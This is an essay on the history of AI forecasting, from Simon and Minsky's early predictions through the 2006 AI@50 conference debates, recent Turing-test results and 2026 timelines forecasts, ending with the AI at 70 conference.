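Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Machines could not do all human work by then. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But Simon was talking about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest, even if a machine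 could do all of it better. So he could expect people to keep jobs and still think that machines would be able to do every one of them.

Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most extreme forecast attributed to him is in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, carelessly called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

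Not everyone in the field agreed with these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty, and 42 per cent in more than fifty. It is also easy to make an early researcher look rash or sensible by choosing the right quotation. Muehlhauser presents Shannon as another cautious voice, and in 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". But Mitchell (2022) quotes Shannon in 1961 as confidently expecting, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

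### From past failures to later forecasts

People often cite the failures of early AI as a reason to dismiss later forecasts. An article in the magazine Skeptic, for example, says that even ardent advocates admit that the quest for human-level intelligence "has been a total failure", and goes on to a history that reaches the 1955 proposal. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

1. In 1955 the leading experts predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon.
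2. It did not.
3. They were wrong because experts on AI expect too much too soon.
4. Today's forecasters are experts of the same kind, answering the same kind of question.
5. So today's forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon deserve little weight.

The argument is flawed because the proposal did not make the prediction attributed to it. The argument could instead use the predictions Simon made in 1960 and Minsky made in 1967, which did fail. But it would then rest on a few prominent optimists and leave out the many computer scientists who expected a longer wait.

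Armstrong and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that AI experts are bad at predicting progress in their field. They think an impartial observer in 1955 should have trusted the Dartmouth group. Its members had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that had needed skilled people. Nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be so much harder for a machine than advanced arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues write that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". Ten years after the proposal, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, was right about much that the experts had missed, including how long good chess programs would take.

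Armstrong and colleagues also analysed 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. The experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's, and more than a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out whether they were right. It is also hard to predict when people will have the new ideas a problem needs. In 2014 they gave the example of trying to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be solved.

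All of this is good evidence that experts' predicted dates are unreliable. The argument depends on those dates always being too early, and the evidence for that is weaker. If nobody can tell when the necessary ideas will come, they may come sooner than experts expect as well as later.

Muehlhauser's history also casts doubt on the claim that later forecasters are in the same position. He found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that researchers then became wary because they remembered the failures. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against promising too much. One period of overconfidence about human-level AI, followed by a long period of caution, is weak evidence for a general rule about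 experts. Today's forecasters can also measure how quickly successive systems improve, while Simon in 1957 had only a handful of programs to judge from.

Muehlhauser is less convincing on how he would have judged the forecast at the time. He guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, and would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he cannot know, and he was writing with fifty years of hindsight. McCarthy and Minsky had spent far more than 40 hours on the subject and were still optimistic.

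The argument still gives us reason to distrust precise dates, even when eminent people offer them, but it does not justify confidence that the thing predicted is far away. In 1967, when Simon's ten years ran out, a critic could fairly have said that he had been wrong about chess. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that no computer would ever be champion, though it took another thirty years for that to become clear.

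## The AI@50 conference: its verdict on fifty years and its forecasts

Dartmouth marked the workshop's anniversary with AI@50, a three-day conference that opened on 13 July 2006. Its director, the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, wanted to celebrate the workshop, assess how far AI had come, and look at where it was going or ought to go. McCarthy, Minsky, More, Selfridge and Solomonoff, who had all attended in 1956, returned for the conference. Younger researchers gave most of the more than forty talks.

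The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, contributed $200,000, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. The grant called for a report on whether AI's original challenges had turned out easier or harder than first thought, and why. DARPA also wanted to know what breakthroughs the next fifty years would need. If anyone wrote that report, it does not seem to have been published.

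Moor told the newspaper that the pioneers "did some of the hard stuff early", but that some of the easy stuff was almost impossible because it takes background knowledge that people pick up over a lifetime and no longer notice. You can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but it still doesn't think about going up or down.

Twenty years later, half of that verdict is out of date, since language models can explain what stairs are for. The half about easy physical jobs still holds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by the following year AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests that robots could not yet do so.

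### Rules or statistics

Dartmouth (2006) opened the conference programme with the 1955 proposal's conjecture, but dropped the words "in principle" and called it a goal. The speakers disagreed about how to pursue it.

Ronald Brachman, then at Yahoo, defended the proposal's idea that much of human thought is manipulating words by rules, arguing that much of AI had rested on it for fifty years. McCarthy, too, still preferred logic. He called early AI a counter-revolution because it was an attack on behaviourism, the school of psychology that had dominated the 1950s and studied only the visible behaviour of people and animals.

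The mathematician David Mumford replied that probability had gradually displaced logic, which was too brittle. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said, "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works."

In the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. A rule-based program needs grammar and facts about telescopes to decide which, and it may produce nothing if the sentence breaks one of its rules. A statistical program counts how often, in thousands of sentences that people have already analysed, a phrase beginning with "with" describes the seeing and how often it describes the person seen. If the split is 70 to 30 in favour of the seeing, it chooses that reading. It will be wrong fairly often, but it always produces an answer, and more text improves its counts.

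Peter Norvig of Google said that statistical methods could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. This example is the most relevant to the conjecture because the team had simulated a skill that its members did not have and did not know how to describe.

Pat Langley thought this was the wrong approach and that AI had to return to its roots in psychology to reach human level. Simon Osindero presented work with Geoffrey Hinton on more powerful neural networks. In 2006 people still disputed how useful such networks would be, but this line of work comes closer to the systems of 2026 than anything else on the programme.

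Jones and Bergen (2025) write in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that today's language models learn from statistics about how people use words and from feedback on their output. It is unclear whether the models' success confirms the Dartmouth conjecture or whether their builders succeeded without relying on it.

The answer depends on what has to be described. Researchers can describe the learning procedure exactly in a few pages. They can also print the billions of numbers that determine everything a trained network does. But nobody can read those numbers as an account of how to hold a conversation, and nobody wrote one before building the machine.

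If the list of numbers counts as a description, the conjecture is almost empty, because every working program then describes itself and the conjecture is true of anything a computer can do. It is more natural to read the conjecture as requiring an account of the skill itself, since the four proposers wrote of a description so precise that someone could then make the machine. Brachman and McCarthy also worked from this reading. The builders of language models bypassed the conjecture in this sense.

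The conjecture looks stronger in its own wording, which mentions learning before any other feature of intelligence. Researchers did manage to describe learning precisely enough for machines to do it, and the machines acquired most of their other skills that way. The proposal asked only for a machine that simulates intelligence, and Rochester had explicitly allowed for routes that did not copy the brain, so the machine need not learn as people do. If the aim were to explain the human mind, as Langley wanted, it would be a serious objection that no child reads nearly as much text as a language model. The conjecture has done well on learning, but it is still an open question whether anyone could describe conversation or humour precisely enough.

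### Kurzweil's date and McCarthy's objection

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest forecast at AI@50, saying we could be confident of a machine able to pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century, by 2031. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many attendees disagreed with Kurzweil.

He gave the talk again on 15 July at the AAAI meeting, where Chao and Aggarwal took notes. He argued that the power of information technology doubles every year, and that people underestimate this because exponential growth looks like a straight line over a short period. A computer with a power of 1 reaches 2 after a year whether it gains 1 or doubles. After 25 years, it reaches 26 by gaining 1 each year, but about 34 million (2²⁵) by doubling.

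Faster machines also need the right programs, and Kurzweil looked partly to the brain for these. The resolution of brain models was also doubling every year. The human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so he thought the brain's basic design must be simple enough to work out, even if the finished brain is complex.

McCarthy replied the next day with a slide headed "Kurzweil's blunder". He argued that nobody could yet extrapolate from existing AI to human-level AI in 2029 or any other year, because human-level AI would come when someone solved certain basic problems. He said this would take "maybe five years. Maybe 500 years", and pointed out that the genetic code came a hundred years after Mendel.

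One of his basic problems was nonmonotonic reasoning. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more, but in everyday reasoning, new facts can overturn it. If someone hires you to build a bird cage, you must presume that the bird can fly until you learn that it is a penguin. Logicians could handle such cases individually but had no general method. Another problem was self-awareness, such as how a robot should know, as you do, that it doesn't know whether the president is sitting or standing at this moment.

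Kurzweil had forecast a passed test and McCarthy was talking about human-level AI, so they were not quite arguing about the same thing. The passed test came first. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human contestant. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. Exclusions left 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half of them.

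| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in that role as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

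On this evidence Kurzweil's forecast came true six years early, but this was an easy version of the test. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Half the games had eight messages or fewer. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to use slang, though this didn't make it any cleverer. Kurzweil had a bet on the question, and his *Why I Think I Will Win* sets stricter conditions. It puts no limit on subject matter and requires a machine that communicates "at least as competently as a person". Five minutes of chat can't establish that. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so one of them might well pass a longer and more hostile test.

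Kurzweil was right about the date but only partly right about the reasons. Computing power mattered enormously, but the successful programs learned from text, and brain scans contributed little to them.

McCarthy was right that you cannot predict from a curve of computing power when somebody will have an idea. His list of necessary ideas has held up less well. A language model will drop the assumption that a bird flies when you mention that it is a penguin, without anyone first having to give the model a general theory of nonmonotonic reasoning. After listing the unsolved problems in his slides, McCarthy himself wondered whether solutions to some of them would follow automatically from a general method.

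### Human-level AI by 2056

At AI@50, McCarthy said human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. This is hard to reconcile with "maybe 500 years" unless he thought the longer waits were unlikely. In October 2006, he wrote that there was still no well-accepted, plausible plan for achieving it.

With thirty years left, his forecast looks safe, and perhaps too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is roughly a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

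Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. They reasonably conclude that their forecasts had been too slow, but the error could also mean that their models are not yet very good at forecasting AI progress.

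Erdil expects a longer wait. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is still sixteen years before McCarthy's deadline.

These numbers count most against Selfridge, who predicted that by 2056 computers would do more planning and incorporate feelings but would not reach human level. Computers already do more planning, since AI systems now do a good part of the research at the companies that build them. Whether they incorporate feelings is harder to say. In half of Jones and Bergen's games the judges asked about topics such as opinions, emotions and humour, and GPT-4.5 still fooled most of them. So it can imitate feelings, which may or may not be what Selfridge meant. His prediction about human-level AI can't be confirmed until 2056, but both Erdil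 and Lifland's group expect it to fail before then.

### Imagination and the singularity

Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. That forecast can be refuted but never confirmed, and mathematics is a fair place to look for a refutation. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Logic still had a role, but it was now used to check the proof, which a computer did, rather than to find it.

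The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the idea may have come from people, and this proof is weaker evidence against More than it looks. But the proof was not an isolated success. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, wrote that month of a "current explosion of maths progress". More's forecast now looks doubtful, at least for mathematics. He also hoped that machines would always remain under human domination. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

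Solomonoff told the conference that really smart machines were not far off. In the abstract of his talk, he argued that computing costs were halving about every 18 months, and that once AI helped to shorten that time, the world would begin to move towards a "singularity", a break beyond which nobody could predict anything. He wrote in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that he would be "much surprised if it took as much as 20 years". That page dates the abstract to 2003, but Royal Holloway's bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* lists the talk as given at AI@50.

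Even counting from the later date, his twenty years ended in July 2026, and people are still making predictions, so he was wrong, though possibly not by much. If METR's estimate is anywhere near correct, the feedback he described has started, and AI is speeding up the technology it depends on.

Minsky offered no date. He said progress needed a few bright researchers following their own ideas instead of their advisers', and he complained that bright students now went into business or law.

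### What the audience thought

People at AI@50 also answered a seven-question poll. One question was when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 per cent answered "More than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "Never". At most 18 per cent therefore expected it by 2056, so McCarthy was more optimistic than most respondents.

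In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, Kurzweil says that the consensus forecast at AI@50 was 50 years, while his own was 23. If the poll is right, the typical forecast was more than 50 years.

The poll is poor evidence of expert opinion, however. Nobody knows how many people took part, and Muehlhauser has pointed out that many were probably college students. The web page with the results has disappeared, and only second-hand descriptions of parts of it survive. The organisers may have collected the answers with an electronic voting system, which they used "extensively" according to Dartmouth's programme.

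The wording is also a problem, because "every aspect of human intelligence" echoes the conjecture and some respondents may have taken it to include consciousness. A person who expected machines to do all human work by 2040, but never to feel anything, could have answered "Never". We therefore can't tell how many of that 41 per cent have been proved wrong. The forecast "More than 50 years" can't be confirmed before 2056.

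### The question in 2026

Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, said at AI@50 that people's vulnerability when confronted with computers might be a more important issue than what computers can do. Hers was one talk on the last morning of the 2006 conference, but twenty years later Dartmouth organised a whole conference around such questions.

The AI at 70 conference met in Hanover on 29–31 October 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation again provided some of the money. According to Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, the theme was what people must do now that AI is here, rather than what AI can do. The organisers asked where AI should never replace human judgement, and who is accountable when it fails.

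Solomonoff warned in 2006 that the danger was political, because computing puts great power in the hands of individuals and governments. At the AI at 70 conference, an audience member asked whether the rules for nuclear weapons could serve as a model for AI. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, thought the comparison quickly broke down. Governments can control nuclear weapons because the material is scarce and the knowledge can be contained. With AI, Baker said, "We're probably already past that point".
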